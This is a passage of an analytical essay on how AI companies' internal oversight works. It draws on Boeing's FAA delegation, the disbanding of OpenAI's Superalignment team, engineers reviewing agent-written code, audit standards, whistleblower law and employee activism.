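Pressure on Boeing's members continued. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of them, and about a third described problems with their independence. That was too few interviews to tell whether matters had improved since 2016, because the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 52 per cent. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's new management structure reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. In September 2025 the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had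 pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The member evidently resisted. The FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for this and other violations.

Embedded assessors have one advantage over Boeing's engineers in that another organisation pays their salaries and decides their promotions. An AI company's own safety researchers have neither that protection nor an equivalent of the FAA role, which gave Boeing's engineers a formal duty to the public that they could cite against a manager.

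### The standing of safety research

A status hierarchy can also weaken oversight without anyone breaking a rule. Researchers at an AI company may work on making models more capable or on making them safer. If capabilities researchers get most of the credit, promotions and computing power, ambitious people will tend to avoid safety work, and managers may take warnings from safety staff less seriously.

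The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power.

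The promise, the departures and the end of the team are on record, but the explanation rests largely on accounts from people who had left or spoke anonymously. A chip shortage could also have led OpenAI to refuse requests across the company. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of each team's requests it granted. An embedded assessor could ask for the same figures, along with promotion rates for safety and capabilities researchers with similar experience.

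The standing of safety researchers also varies between companies. Leike joined Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and which emphasizes safety when recruiting. A safety researcher there may have more prestige but also feel more loyal to the company, and that loyalty can make it harder to criticize.

The most prestigious safety research may be the kind that also improves products. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that safety researchers had helped develop. Users preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger, and the technique became central to ChatGPT. Companies have an obvious reason to reward such work. Research that shows a product should be delayed has no such commercial benefit, so safety researchers who want status could shift towards the problems customers notice most. This is plausible, but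 confirming it would require data on budgets and promotions.

### Engineers who supervise AI agents

Engineers at these companies increasingly oversee AI in their daily work. Anthropic stated in its August report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Engineers who used to write code now set tasks for agents, review their work and decide what to accept. This changes their occupational identity as well as their routine, and those who took pride in writing code may find reviewing it dull.

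The figure shows who writes the code but not how carefully anyone reads it. In an earlier study, from 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude, and some worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise it. Models have improved greatly since then, so engineers probably delegate much more now, which may make the loss of skills a more serious concern.

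Engineers are unlikely to give a reliable answer when asked how well they supervise AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools they used are now out of date, but people probably have not become much better at judging their own performance. Engineers may also have reasons to underestimate AI when asked whether it could replace them. METR raised related doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February report, including about its small size and how it framed the questions.

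A company could test its engineers, as a regulator could test doctors. It could plant known faults in the code that AI agents write, see how many the engineers catch, and repeat the test on a busy day. An engineer who catches most faults when reviewing ten changes a day may miss many more when reviewing a hundred, and promoting engineers for the amount of code they deliver would encourage them to accept the hundred.

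### Attempts to build a profession

Some organizations are trying to give AI auditors common standards. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The institute and outside collaborators proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest is a limited check, and the highest would be rigorous enough to withstand deception by the company. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to present a six-week review as a full audit. The International Organization for Standardization has also set requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, but a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model.

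Standards for the competence of individual evaluators are less developed. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so it has a stake in the standards. A licensing exam could keep out incompetent evaluators, but if today's evaluators wrote it, they could use it to exclude rivals. The field changes so fast that the exam might be outdated within a year.

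Whistleblower protection has advanced further. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares, often most of their wealth, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice. Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public about serious risks.

California then passed a law, in force since January 2026, that protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of these reports, so it would probably not protect an employee merely for speaking to METR. Adding embedded assessors to the list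 would be a simple way to close that gap, as long as they were required to protect trade secrets.

Employees have also organised, with mixed results for oversight. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Google let its contract expire, and other companies took over the work. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of the company's military ties.

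The most powerful collective action by an AI company's staff overturned a decision by the board responsible for overseeing the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had the legal authority to remove the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. AI researchers can evidently put as much pressure on an employer as a pilots' union can. Many employees believed the board had acted badly and had not explained itself, but they also had shares that they were about to sell at a high price.
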